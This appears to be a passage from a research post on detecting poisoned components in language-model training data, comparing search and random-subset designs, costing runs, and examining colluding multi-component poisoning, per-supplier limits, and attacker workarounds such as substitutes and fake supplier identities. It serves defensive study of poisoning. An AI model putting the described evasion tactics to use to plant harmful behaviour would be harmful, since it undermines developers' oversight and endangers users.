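The search needs about half as many runs as random subsets when there is little noise, but more when there is a lot. Heavy noise favors random subsets because every run helps to estimate the effect of every component, while repeated runs in a search help to settle only one test at a time. However, the random design depends on choosing a suitable probability of including each component.

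Time may matter more than the number of runs. Twelve 21-day runs like the one for Olmo 3 would take 252 days if done one after another. A batch of 24 would take 126 days on a cluster that can do four runs at a time. A developer could also test three prefixes at once and cut the range to a quarter in each round. That would also take 126 days, with 18 runs in six rounds, and it doesn't require that there be only one harmful pair.

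### Poisoning spread over several components

Components can each pass an individual check and still be harmful together. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, March 2026) showed this for adapters, which are small add-on modules for language models. Checking 10,000 components individually takes 10,000 tests, but checking every pair would take about 50 million.

If someone has seen the harmful behavior, a developer doesn't need to test all pairs. Finding the pair among 64 environments takes 12 runs, whether it was planted or accidental. If an attacker has added substitutes, the search for a set whose removal stops the behavior still works, but takes about six runs for each component it has to remove.

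Defenders can also limit how many components one supplier controls. Suppose 16 suppliers provide four environments each. If suppliers don't cooperate, a deliberately planted pair must come from a single supplier, which leaves 96 pairs to check instead of 2,016, and no supplier has enough environments to plant a group of five. A supplier that provided 32 environments could plant any of 496 pairs or over 200,000 groups of five.

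The developer can also treat each supplier as one component. Leaving out one supplier at a time takes 16 runs, and each run removes any planted group from that supplier along with any substitutes it provided. The limit keeps these tests informative because each one removes only a sixteenth of the environments. If a supplier provided half of them, leaving it out might make the behavior disappear for many unrelated reasons.

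An attacker can get around the limit by posing as several suppliers. With four environments per supplier, the attack with ten skills and two sources for each would take five identities. The limit therefore depends on how well suppliers' identities are checked. An attacker might also plant a single component that becomes harmful when combined with someone else's harmless data. The limit doesn't prevent this, but leaving out the attacker's environments would still stop the behavior.
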